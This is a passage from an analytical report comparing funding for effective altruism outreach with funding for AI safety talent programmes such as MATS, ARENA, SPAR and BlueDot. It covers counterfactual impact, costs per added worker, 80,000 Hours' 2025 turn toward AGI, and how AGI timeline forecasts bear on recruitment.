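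Robinson's own career supports his argument. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help others as much as possible, but he still thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged people in technology. Long conversations with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor, changed his mind. Zabel had worried about the opposite case, in which someone would work on the risk but is put off by EA's philosophy. Robinson accepted that such people exist too, and neither he nor Zabel could say which kind is more common.

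Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had made the best-known case for AI safety groups earlier in 2023, also came to think more highly of EA outreach. At an EA Global panel in Boston later that year, he said he was surprised by how many of the most involved members of his AI safety group had come from EA or joined it afterwards. He thought EA was unusually good at getting people to act on their beliefs. He also expected governments to take up some of the concerns about AI, which would make it more useful for people in EA to work on stranger problems that others ignored.

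Robinson took the arguments against his approach seriously: a scandal in one part of EA can hurt people in every other part, some members drive themselves too hard in trying to do the most good, and specialists build expertise and contacts that generalists don't. But he thought CEA should try to fix EA's problems before giving up on it. One commenter found the principles too vague to predict what CEA would do differently. Several disliked his description of the community as CEA's team rather than its customers, because they thought it would make complaints easier to ignore.

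In practice, CEA still gave AI more attention than other causes. A third of the main-stage talks at EA Global in 2023 covered subjects common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% were about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animals. CEA's introductory course spent three weeks on longtermism, risks from AI and the argument that this may be the most important century in history. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that it got too much.

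Funding was part of the reason. Most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team, and Robinson would have felt it was wrong to spend it on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also had to show progress on the measures its funders cared about. Robinson wanted a wider range of donors, but expected those focused on other causes to pay less for community building. West had predicted much the same in January.

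A funder who cared only about AI risk could therefore support CEA in 2024 without paying for equal attention to every cause. That unequal attention also makes the label somewhat misleading for everyone else, although Robinson was open about it. CEA's *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, kept the principles-first approach.

### The EA Infrastructure Fund narrows its scope

The EA Infrastructure Fund had chosen the same direction eight months before Robinson's post. In *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Linch, calebp and Barnes, 2023), the fund's managers admitted that their grants had been somewhat scattershot, which made it hard to know what to aim for and for donors to judge the results. They proposed focusing on research that compares causes, on communities of people who want to help others impartially and ambitiously, and on tools and services for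 both, especially ones that improve reasoning.

The change also gave donors a clearer choice. The Long-Term Future Fund was already the natural place for AI safety donations, so the two funds would overlap less.

At about the same time, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to EA Funds' Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund with matching money. It offered $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund. EA Funds welcomed the greater independence but expected to spend much more time raising money and to turn down some good applications. By early January 2024, the Infrastructure Fund had claimed about $1.5 million in matching money. One of its managers guessed that, unlike the Long-Term Future Fund, it wouldn't reach the limit without a special effort.

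Both funds had the same offer, so that guess suggests that small donors preferred AI safety to EA infrastructure. It is weak evidence, because the Infrastructure Fund had only just announced its new purpose and the Long-Term Future Fund pays for research as well as recruitment. In a 2024 update, the managers were still content with the narrower scope. Later, when EA Funds advertised for a new head of the Infrastructure Fund, it called the fund's future focus an open question.

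### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team had made more than 1,270 grants by the time of these changes, worth over $440 million in total. That figure includes years before 2022 and doesn't separate EA outreach from AI safety field-building. Some of the pieces have published amounts:

| Spending | Period | Amount | Type of outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three EA Global conferences | 2024 | About $4.2 million | EA, but one covered only catastrophic risks |
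| CEA's expense grants to EA university groups | August 2023 to June 2024 | $122,077 | EA |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to Kairos | October 2024 | $886,285 | AI safety |
| Its grant to the Global Challenges Project for student workshops | November 2024 | $496,000 | AI safety and biosecurity |
| Its career grants to individuals | 2022 to 2025 | $7,486,651 | Any catastrophic risk |

The conference figure is an estimate based on the about $675,000 that attendees paid in 2024, which CEA says covered 16% of the cost. The amounts for workshops and careers come from Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project — General Support (November 2024)* and Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*.

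A funder can't add these up into two totals because the categories overlap too much. The Global Challenges Project also received $687,589 from Open Philanthropy for EA community building, including a summer programme for leaders of EA groups, so it belongs in both categories. A total based on Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk heading would also include $85,000 for projects to grow the EA community (*Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects*) and $595,426 for teaching the public and wealthy donors about effective giving (*Longview Philanthropy — Effective Giving Information Sharing*).

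From mid-2022 to the end of 2024, the University Organizer Fellowship funded EA groups and AI safety groups through the same application, often at the same universities. The most useful missing figure is how much it gave to each kind of group. With those amounts and a record of what each group's members did next, a funder could compare the two with much less guesswork about cost.

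## What courses, fellowships and EA programmes have produced

Organisers of both EA and AI safety programmes publish figures on what their participants did next, but they rarely show what those people would have done without the programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and ARENA, a machine learning course in London. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

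### Four AI safety programmes

MATS is among the most selective of these programmes. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Automated screening and scoring cut them to 804. Mentors then ranked 189 of those, and MATS offered places to 126 and waitlisted the other 63. According to Ryan Kidd, who speaks for MATS in public discussions, 80% of people who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety, and 10% have founded an organisation or team. He estimates that each additional fellow costs $40,800.

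In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which can mean anything from a funded project to a gap between jobs. People who have left a field are less likely to answer its surveys. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing this work, the combined share would fall from 78% to 36%.

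ARENA teaches the engineering skills that technical safety research requires. Its five-week course in May and June 2026 received 571 applications, and 27 people started. Six of the 26 who finished had full-time jobs in AI safety by the end, but all six had secured them before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted directly from their taking part.

The stronger evidence for ARENA is about learning. Participants' ratings of their own skill at testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. On average, they thought they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than learning it faster.

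SPAR, which Kairos runs, is much larger. It received 6,000 applications for a recent round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos searched for past participants in all its programmes and found about 80 in full-time jobs at organisations it considers central to AI safety. It says in a job advertisement that it has trained more than 1,000 people, so those 80 are less than 8% of the total. This share isn't comparable with MATS's 80%, because Kairos used a stricter definition and many of its participants are students who joined recently.

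BlueDot Impact has trained the most people but gives the least detail about its results. It has raised $35 million and advertises that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an "impactful role" and no count of the graduates behind the percentage. In an older profile, when it had trained over 7,000 people, BlueDot Impact said that hundreds of its graduates worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, which would be roughly 3% to 14% of those trained.

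| | Latest intake | Applicants offered a place | Cost per participant | Reported outcome | Evidence that the programme caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 126 offers | 5.7% | $40,800 per additional fellow | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety | Alumni's opinions |
| ARENA | 27 | 5–6% | No comparable figure | 6 of 26 had safety jobs, all secured beforehand | Participants' estimates of time saved |
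| SPAR | More than 500 | At least 8% | No comparable figure | About 80 people in central safety jobs, across all Kairos programmes | Surveys before and after, and participants' histories |
| BlueDot Impact | More than 10,000 since 2022 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 25% in "impactful roles" | None published |

ARENA's range reflects its own report, which gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another.

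### What would have happened anyway

When MATS surveyed its alumni, 78% of those who answered about their publications said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The figure combines two very different answers, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. It also doesn't show how many alumni would have found safety jobs without MATS.

In the same survey, about 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would probably have reached the field anyway, in which case MATS may be good at finding future researchers but produce few. But people might also be willing to work unpaid because they have no other way into the field. Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers faster, and that anyone who could go straight into a good job would presumably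 do so.

Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, argued in 2024 that people sign up because they are already interested, so organisers can't tell which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

A programme that gets someone a job may not have added a worker, because the employer might otherwise have hired somebody equally good. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, skills came up most often, with 32 mentions, but 30 people mentioned a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV can move one candidate ahead of another without improving the research, although it saves employers some work in choosing.

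How often graduates displace other candidates depends on how hard the jobs are to fill. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out. If these candidates can already do the work, another graduate may just displace one of them, but if posts are empty because nobody is good enough, a programme that trains people to a higher standard adds workers. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, thinks the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. That makes displacement more likely among junior researchers.

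### Following the people who just missed a place

Thomas-Walters proposes testing the first part of this with a regression discontinuity design. Most programmes score applicants and admit those above a cutoff, and people just above and just below it should be nearly alike. If those just above it are much more likely to work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably made the difference. Researchers could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn, but they would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use the old scores.

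MATS's waiting list could provide a simpler test. If 80% of the 126 people offered places in 2026 and 60% of the 63 on the waiting list ended up in AI safety, a standard statistical test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were only 10 percentage points, the chance would be about 30%, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts or pool its data with other programmes. The comparison would still be imperfect, because mentors preferred the people who got offers and some of those on the waiting list may find another fellowship.

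An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, objected that such a study would measure the wrong people. The organiser expects that the best three participants in a group of 15 will often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and those three are far from the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If so, the programme would deserve little of the credit for their success.

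Kidd worried about a suggestion to randomise admissions for different reasons. He expects AGI within a few years, and mentors volunteer their time on the understanding that they can choose whom to work with. A study of past applicants would avoid both problems, because no programme would have to change how it admits people. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, so it may know considerably more than the public does.

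ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment that included its survey response rate and full cost per outcome. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### The cost of one more AI safety worker

MATS's figures are enough for a rough estimate. If each additional fellow costs $40,800 and 80% go on to work in AI safety, MATS pays $51,000 per alumnus in the field. Dividing by the counterfactual share, *k*, gives the cost of each person who would not otherwise be there:

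$$\text{cost per additional worker}=\frac{\$40{,}800}{0.8 \times k}$$

| Counterfactual share | Cost per additional worker |
|---|---|
| 100% | $51,000 |
| 75% | $68,000 |
| 50% | $102,000 |
| 25% | $204,000 |
| 10% | $510,000 |

Nobody has measured *k*, so any of these figures could be right, and the highest is ten times the lowest. The other inputs are probably somewhat favourable to MATS. The $40,800 is the cost of expanding an existing programme and may leave out some fixed costs. The 80% describes people MATS chose when it had fewer places, and those admitted to additional places may do less well.

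On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the benefit of people starting work sooner because of MATS. Suppose *k* is 25%, and the remaining alumni start six months earlier than they otherwise would have, with five years left before the critical decisions. Each of them then contributes a tenth of a worker's time, and the cost falls from $204,000 to about $157,000. Displacement raises the cost. If *k* is 50% but half the jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, who then leaves the field, the cost doubles from $102,000 to $204,000.

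AI Safety Camp, a much cheaper programme, commissioned an outside assessment that used surveys and career tracking to try to estimate its counterfactual effect. The assessors concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. This is well below MATS's cost per researcher, even if MATS deserved credit for all its alumni. But the assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so some of those counted may have become researchers without it. The cost per researcher also doesn't account for researchers' quality, and MATS spends more partly because it hopes to produce better ones.

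### What EA outreach has produced

No EA programme seems to have a figure comparable to MATS's 80%. CEA doesn't publish how many of its course graduates and conference attendees later take jobs in AI safety. The main evidence on what EA outreach achieves is the 2024 EA Survey, which asked people how they got involved in EA.

Respondents could choose as many influences as they liked. About 59% chose 80,000 Hours, 45% chose personal contact with people in EA and 31% chose an EA group. EA Global and EAGx conferences each got about 15%. The 80,000 Hours figure is slightly inflated because the organisation sent many people to the survey. Excluding those respondents, it was 53%.

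Groups and conferences mattered more to the people who became highly engaged. Among these respondents, 41% named an EA group, compared with 19% of the less engaged, and 25% named EA Global, compared with 3%. The comparison is partly circular, because going to conferences is one of the ways people become highly engaged.

Rethink Priorities also read 1,196 people's accounts of how they first heard of EA. Deliberate outreach, such as an advertisement or a talk, accounted for 31%. Another 24% found something people in EA had made, such as a book, on their own. The remaining 45% heard in some other way, often from a friend. Outreach and EA-made material together therefore led to first contact in a little over half of cases, although they may have helped the others later on.

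This is better evidence about where members come from than most AI safety programmes have, but it measures involvement in EA rather than careers. It also leaves out everyone who took an introductory course and lost interest.

80,000 Hours has reported 15 cases in which it recommended a candidate to an organisation that hadn't otherwise been considering them, and the organisation hired them. That is the only evidence Thomas-Walters found on what employers would have done otherwise, though it doesn't show how good their next choice would have been.

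At least one study of EA conferences has used a comparison group. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed EAGx attendees and compared changes in their answers with changes among other people. Thomas-Walters pointed out that they could have used the conferences' admissions decisions to form the two groups but did not. People who choose to attend might have changed differently from others even without the conference, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

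Without direct figures, a funder can still estimate how many additional AI safety workers EA outreach would have to produce to match MATS's cost of $102,000 each, which assumes a counterfactual share of 50%. EA Global cost about $1,600 per attendee in 2024, so a conference would have to produce one additional worker for every 64 attendees. If that worker also needed a $40,800 fellowship, the conference would have to produce one for every 38 attendees.

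EA student groups have a much lower target, because CEA's expense grants averaged only about $2,350. One additional worker a year from every 43 groups would be enough, although this leaves out organisers' unpaid time and CEA's staff. Neither target looks impossible, but nobody has shown that EA programmes meet them. The calculations also leave out what EA outreach does for other causes.

### EA members and AI safety fellows

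Many careers follow the path assumed in the calculation that ends with a fellowship. If fellows usually discover AI safety through EA, then EA outreach is an earlier stage of the same path, and a funder who cuts it may weaken the fellowships a few years later.

No fellowship seems to publish the share of its participants who first came through EA, so the only evidence is indirect. ARENA deliberately advertises in a few places where people already know something about AI safety, including the 80,000 Hours job board. Some readers found that board through EA, but others were looking for a job.

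Ben West gave rough figures in the comments on Koehler's *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025). More than 80% of people on the least glamorous AI safety projects he had worked on were in EA. The share usually seemed to be under 25% on the trust and safety teams of leading AI companies, which deal with misuse of their products. These are one person's impressions, and neither figure describes a fellowship, but they suggest that the share of people in EA varies widely across the field.

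Some people also go through more than one programme, so programmes' counterfactual shares can overlap. Chris Clay collected the career histories of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that about a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, and 13 had moved between SPAR and MATS. If someone would never have heard of AI safety without an EA course, and would never have found a job without MATS, both programmes can claim a counterfactual share of 100%, even though together they produced only one worker.

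Funders need to know which stage is holding people back. MATS turns away about 94% of its applicants, so an EA group achieves very little by sending it one more average applicant. The group adds something only if its recruit is better than the person who would otherwise have had the place, or has a skill that the other applicants lack. An additional place at MATS, by contrast, could go to someone on the waiting list whom a mentor has already approved.

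That favours paying for places over paying for more applicants, at least for people who want to do technical research. But places require mentors, and Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. EA outreach could be more useful if it brought in people who could become mentors or managers, though a first-year student would probably take years to become one.

### Do graduates strengthen AI companies?

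So far these estimates have counted every job in AI safety as a gain. Critics object that some trainees go on to do capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, and that even those who do safety research inside an AI company may help it develop AI faster.

In 2023, commenters on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* argued about how much AI safety field-building contributes to capabilities research. One guessed that university AI safety groups produced about one person's worth of capabilities research for every 20 of safety research. Another said they would be surprised if the ratio were even as good as one to ten. Others knew of people who had wanted safety jobs, failed to find them and gone into capabilities instead. Some MATS participants had joked that they might have to do the same.

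Jeyapragasan guessed that a group could produce more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher and still do good. He thought so many people were already working on capabilities that a few more would make little difference. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, made a similar but more cautious argument, estimating that one safety researcher made up for five to ten people in capabilities. Even at the lower figure, a programme would do net harm only if more than five-sixths of its researchers went into capabilities.

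The available placement figures are far below that. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS later listed three such alumni for transparency, two of whom had replied too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. A rough estimate from Clay's data put about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Most of the alumni still in AI safety worked for non-profits.

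These shares are probably too low, because people who have left safety work have less reason to answer MATS's survey or to mention an old fellowship on LinkedIn. But even a true share of 20% would be far below the point at which Kidd's argument fails.

The argument is open to question, though. One commenter on Kairos's 2026 announcement imagined that companies need one safety researcher for every nine people in capabilities to keep up their current pace. If they can easily hire capabilities researchers but struggle to find safety researchers, training more safety researchers would speed up AI progress. The scarcity of safety researchers would then be a reason for concern rather than reassurance. Counting capabilities jobs can't settle whether this is happening, because the harm would come from safety work itself.

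In September 2025, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said that EA's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic". She was answering Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours and had argued that EA teaches people to make flexible decisions about AI. Elmore thought EA was stuck on the idea that the answer was to get a powerful job at an AI company or work with one, and that young members were afraid to disagree. She argued that recruiting more of them would not teach them to think flexibly. Before EA grew, she wanted it to regain its willingness to do unglamorous work.

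West shared some of Elmore's annoyance at people who preferred the status, pay and comfort of the leading companies. But in his experience, people in EA were also the most likely to do the unglamorous work, which is why he gave his figures of under 25% and over 80%. Elmore replied that she was concerned about the overall effect. She said there was plenty of useful technical work elsewhere in theory, but in practice the companies attracted the people EA trained, and that changed the movement's culture.

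Both could be right. Suppose the companies employ 400 people on such teams, 20% from EA, and small independent projects employ 50, 80% from EA. Then people from EA make up most of the small projects' staff, as West observed, but twice as many people from EA work for the companies (80 against 40).

The published placement figures don't settle the question. Clay found that most alumni who work in AI safety are at non-profits, which counts against Elmore's claim, at least for fellowships. But the 4.5% estimate leaves out safety teams at AI companies, which are central to Elmore's complaint. MATS's 2025 alumni survey doesn't help either, because its categories overlap. In most cohorts, large majorities are listed both as working for an AI safety organisation and as working for a leading AI company.

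Some evidence suggests that the companies attract fellows. When MATS asked an earlier cohort where they wanted to work, the three most popular employers were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Defenders of that preference pointed out that some safety research requires access to the most advanced models, and that the companies are good places for inexperienced researchers to learn. BlueDot's profile lists its graduates at Anthropic and DeepMind as a success, but Elmore would probably see many of those jobs as part of the problem.

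A funder who agrees with Elmore should stop counting jobs at the leading AI companies as successes. If a quarter of MATS's placements were at those companies, the cost of each additional worker would rise from $102,000 to $136,000, assuming a counterfactual share of 50%. If those jobs did harm, the true cost would be higher still.

This objection doesn't clearly favour either kind of outreach. Elmore criticised people who come to AI safety through EA, but AI safety fellowships can send people to the same AI companies, and often have mentors who work there. A funder who shares her concern can ask any programme to report how many graduates work for AI companies and in which roles, and favour programmes that also prepare people for government, independent research and advocacy.

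## 80,000 Hours turns to AGI in 2025, and the argument from speed

80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI six months before Koehler, who worked there, argued with Elmore about EA's influence on AI safety. The decision mattered to the rest of EA because so many people had got involved through the organisation's career advice. 80,000 Hours reports that 34% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named it among the largest influences on how much good they could do, second only to personal connections. Readers could find articles on pandemics, nuclear weapons or factory farming, use the career guide to choose between these problems, and apply for a free call with an adviser. In 2024 the organisation spent about $10.4 million. Its website had 6.6 million visits, its advisers held 1,317 calls and its job board listed about 5,500 vacancies.

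80,000 Hours had always treated some of these problems as more important than others. It had ranked AI risk first since 2016, and most of the 2023 working group had wanted it to be more explicit about such priorities. Niel Bowerman, a member of that group, became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024.

### What changed in March 2025

Bowerman (2025) announced the decision on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AI were still unsettled, so people who entered the field quickly could help shape them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to fix that first.

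80,000 Hours kept its existing articles online but would stop producing new ones unrelated to AGI. The job board would still list other jobs, with a higher bar for them, and a commercial publisher would still release a new edition of the career guide. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, not by how closely it was related to AI, so an article on AI-assisted bioweapons could still qualify. They would do less to build the EA community and almost no research on careers unrelated to AI.

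The new strategy has features of both kinds of outreach. 80,000 Hours (2026) recruits mainly for one problem, but still calls itself cause-neutral and says it would change its focus if it no longer thought that problem was the most pressing. Much like an EA group, it also looks for people who care impartially about others, pay attention to scale and want to find out what is true.

### What the reviews report

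Most of the growth in 2025 came from video. In July, 80,000 Hours released a film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to 80,000 Hours' video team, people had watched it for 1.4 million hours by December. The film cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. In 2024, 80,000 Hours' total spending came to about $18 for each hour people spent on its content, although that spending also paid for advising and the job board.

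The two figures are hard to compare because the video team thought an hour of watching could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading the website. By that estimate, the film cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. The team had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

There is more evidence about jobs. For its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. At the 45 employers with usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates came from the board. Employers were as satisfied as the year before but received more weak applications. The board still lists jobs outside AI, so some of these placements were in other fields.

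Headhunting, in which staff suggest candidates to employers, fits the new strategy best. 80,000 Hours paused it in 2021 because advising seemed more cost-effective, then restarted it in 2023, partly because shorter timelines had made quick results more valuable. By mid-2025 it had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which it had made some difference. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, reports more than 40 placements since 2025 and 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. But about half the people employers hired had never been in the headhunters' database.

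None of this shows whether the new strategy has put more people into AI safety than the old one would have. Headhunting had restarted two years before the announcement, the video programme was already planned, and advisers were already prioritising people interested in AI.

### Objections to the change

The most common worry was that EA would lose a general way for newcomers to find it. One commenter on the announcement wanted to keep a lean version of the old 80,000 Hours and launch the AI work under another name, thinking that newer projects couldn't quickly replace thirteen years of trust and search rankings. That trust and those rankings also made the existing website valuable for the AI work. 80,000 Hours replied that a separate site remained possible, but that the current one didn't convey how urgent its staff thought AI was. A new site would also need time to find an audience.

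The head of 80,000 Hours' video programme expected the focus on AGI to bring fewer people into EA, but thought the change was worthwhile anyway. 80,000 Hours also conceded that it might reach its traditional audience less well, which could even reduce its effect on AI, though it hoped to attract people whom the broader approach had missed. One student, who had moved from clinical medicine to biosecurity after browsing the site's list of problems, thought they would probably never have joined EA if they had found only AI there.

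Others preferred the openness. One commenter said that the most influential people in EA had long cared mainly about AI, and that young people could make better-informed choices now that this was official. The announcement also dealt with some of the concealment that had worried the 2023 working group.

Another career service, Probably Good, has taken up some of the general work. It received a large grant in late 2024, before 80,000 Hours announced its change, and has since helped more than 85 people move into careers it considers impactful, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. It is unknown how many would have moved without its help, as with most of the programmes in the previous section.

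A second objection was that 80,000 Hours would lose credibility for years if AI progress levelled off. Koehler agreed that its reputation might suffer, but said that slow progress would probably be better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having stated an uncertain view openly. Another commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours could also gain credibility by being right early. AI progress hasn't stalled so far. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that it was running at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

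It is less clear what would make 80,000 Hours reverse its decision. It set a fairly high threshold for doing so and planned to work out what the warning signs would be, but named no date or forecast. Its timelines have since lengthened a little. After January 2026, the wording in its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* changed from "AGI by 2030" to AGI "within the next decade". Staff now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they gave neither period a probability above 50%.

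The strategy stayed the same, which is reasonable because AGI in 2033 would still leave little time to prepare, but this suggests the 2030 date wasn't essential to the decision. If 80,000 Hours published a condition for abandoning the bet, such as a median forecast later than 2045, outsiders could tell whether it had failed.

### The argument from speed

The argument 80,000 Hours applied to itself also applies to the choice between funding EA groups and AI safety groups. If AGI may be only a few years away, a funder should prefer whatever gets people into useful work soonest. People who join an AI safety programme can start learning the field at once, while people who join an EA group first learn to compare causes. EA group members may well choose a different cause, and those who choose AI safety still need the same training.

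MacAskill's reasoning in October 2025 suggests that this matters less for student groups than it seems. He assumed that a typical member of a university EA group is 20 years old and that almost all members need three years before they contribute meaningfully to AI safety, so they would start in 2028 at the earliest. They would have a few years to work if AGI arrived around his median date, but almost none if it came much sooner, and extra technical researchers are most needed on those shorter timelines. He didn't think the argument was decisive yet, but expected it to get stronger over the next couple of years.

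The three-year delay applies to any student of that age, whichever group they join. A doctoral student in machine learning might need much less time, as might an experienced security engineer or civil servant. The argument from speed is therefore partly about whom to recruit, as well as whether to begin with EA or with AI.

### What the forecasts imply

Funders have no settled date to plan around. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo of the project got roughly the same answer from three methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, how long a coding task AI can complete, and AI companies' revenue. He also extrapolated from the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated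 coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Another forecaster put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

These forecasts fluctuate considerably. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Within months, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

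A rough calculation shows what such dates mean for recruitment. Suppose each recruit needs *L* years to become useful, and the decisions that settle how advanced AI turns out come *T* years from now. The recruit contributes for *T* − *L* years, or not at all if *L* is longer. Averaging over several possible timelines, each with probability *p*, gives

$$\text{expected years of work}=\sum_i p_i \times \max(0,\ T_i-L)$$

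The table assumes that everyone is recruited in January 2027, that students in AI safety groups need MacAskill's three years, and that students in EA groups need one more year to choose a cause. The earlier example of two student groups had the same one-year gap but shorter delays. The first average uses the 60% and 80% forecasts, which leave a 20% chance for the long timeline. The second uses probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, invented to fit 80,000 Hours' current view.

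| Recruit and time needed | Short: decisions in January 2030 | Medium: January 2035 | Long: January 2047 | Average, 60/20/20 | Average, 30/40/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced professional, 1 year | 2 | 7 | 19 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Student in an AI safety group, 3 years | 0 | 5 | 17 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Student in an EA group, 4 years | 0 | 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Under either set of probabilities, the student from the AI safety group contributes only about 10% more than the student from the EA group, because neither contributes anything on the short timeline and a year's head start hardly matters on the long one. The gap is largest if the decisions come soon after the first student is ready. If they came in January 2032, the AI safety student would have worked for two years and the EA student for one.

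The professional's advantage over the AI safety student is much bigger, at 45% on the first set of probabilities. It would be bigger still if the long timeline counted for less, as it should if many other people will have joined the field by then. If only the first five years of each person's work count, the first set of averages becomes 3.2 for the professional, 2.0 for the AI safety student and 1.8 for the EA student.

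The arrival of an automated coder is an imperfect proxy for the date of the critical decisions. It would come before AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, and AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Either could mean that students have more time than the table shows. But Kokotajlo's extrapolations of mid-2027 and early 2028 would leave even the professional almost no time, and a funder who believed them would do better to support people already in the field.

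MacAskill doubted that funders should plan mainly for the shortest timelines. He expected those to be especially chaotic, making it harder to know what helps, while longer timelines would give a movement time to grow and learn. According to a summary on Brapodd (2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours similarly argued in a May 2026 podcast interview that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest of his scenarios, which range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A new graduate and a senior official have very different influence now, so they should time their work differently.

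For a funder, this strengthens the case for headhunting and for courses aimed at professionals much more than the case for replacing EA student groups with AI safety ones. A 10% advantage is smaller than the uncertainty about almost everything else in the comparison, including how many students each group attracts and how many would have found the field anyway. Speed also depends on the career stage of the people recruited, so EA outreach to mid-career professionals can be faster than an AI safety group that recruits only first-year students.

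### Why MacAskill wanted both kinds of group

MacAskill thought universities had probably moved too far from EA groups towards AI safety groups, although he said he didn't know the details of local groups. Besides the delay, he cited students' time and openness to explore strange new questions about a world with AGI. Exploring these questions was part of his wider proposal for EA. Some of them will still matter after companies have solved alignment or failed to, so a student who needs three years to get started isn't necessarily too late.

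The best counterargument he had heard was that AI safety is booming, and a campus with only an EA group will miss the chance to build on students' current interest in it. He thought this argument was strong enough that his verdict on any particular campus would depend on the details.

Student groups' experience since 2022 supports the counterargument, because AI safety groups usually drew more applicants. In the calculation above, a boom increases the number of recruits without giving any of them more time. It may also lower a group's counterfactual share, as Jeyapragasan recognised in 2023. The boom is therefore a better reason to fund AI safety groups than the argument from speed, but a weaker one than the application figures alone suggest.

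His best guess was that universities should have both kinds of group where possible, that AI safety groups should cover more than technical safety and its governance, and that the two should hold many of their events on the transition to AGI together. A small campus with only one good organiser still has to choose one kind of group. AI safety organisers might resist joint events, since those at the 2024 workshop had voted against joint social events with EA groups, but a talk on how AI could concentrate power would probably be easier to share than a social event.

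### Whether short timelines make other causes pointless

The speed argument can also weaken the case for EA outreach to a funder with several causes. Such a funder credits outreach for the people it sends into global health, animal welfare and other fields, but that credit disappears if AGI is about to make those people's work irrelevant.

Clatterbuck (2025), in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, examined this claim for Rethink Priorities and found three versions of it:

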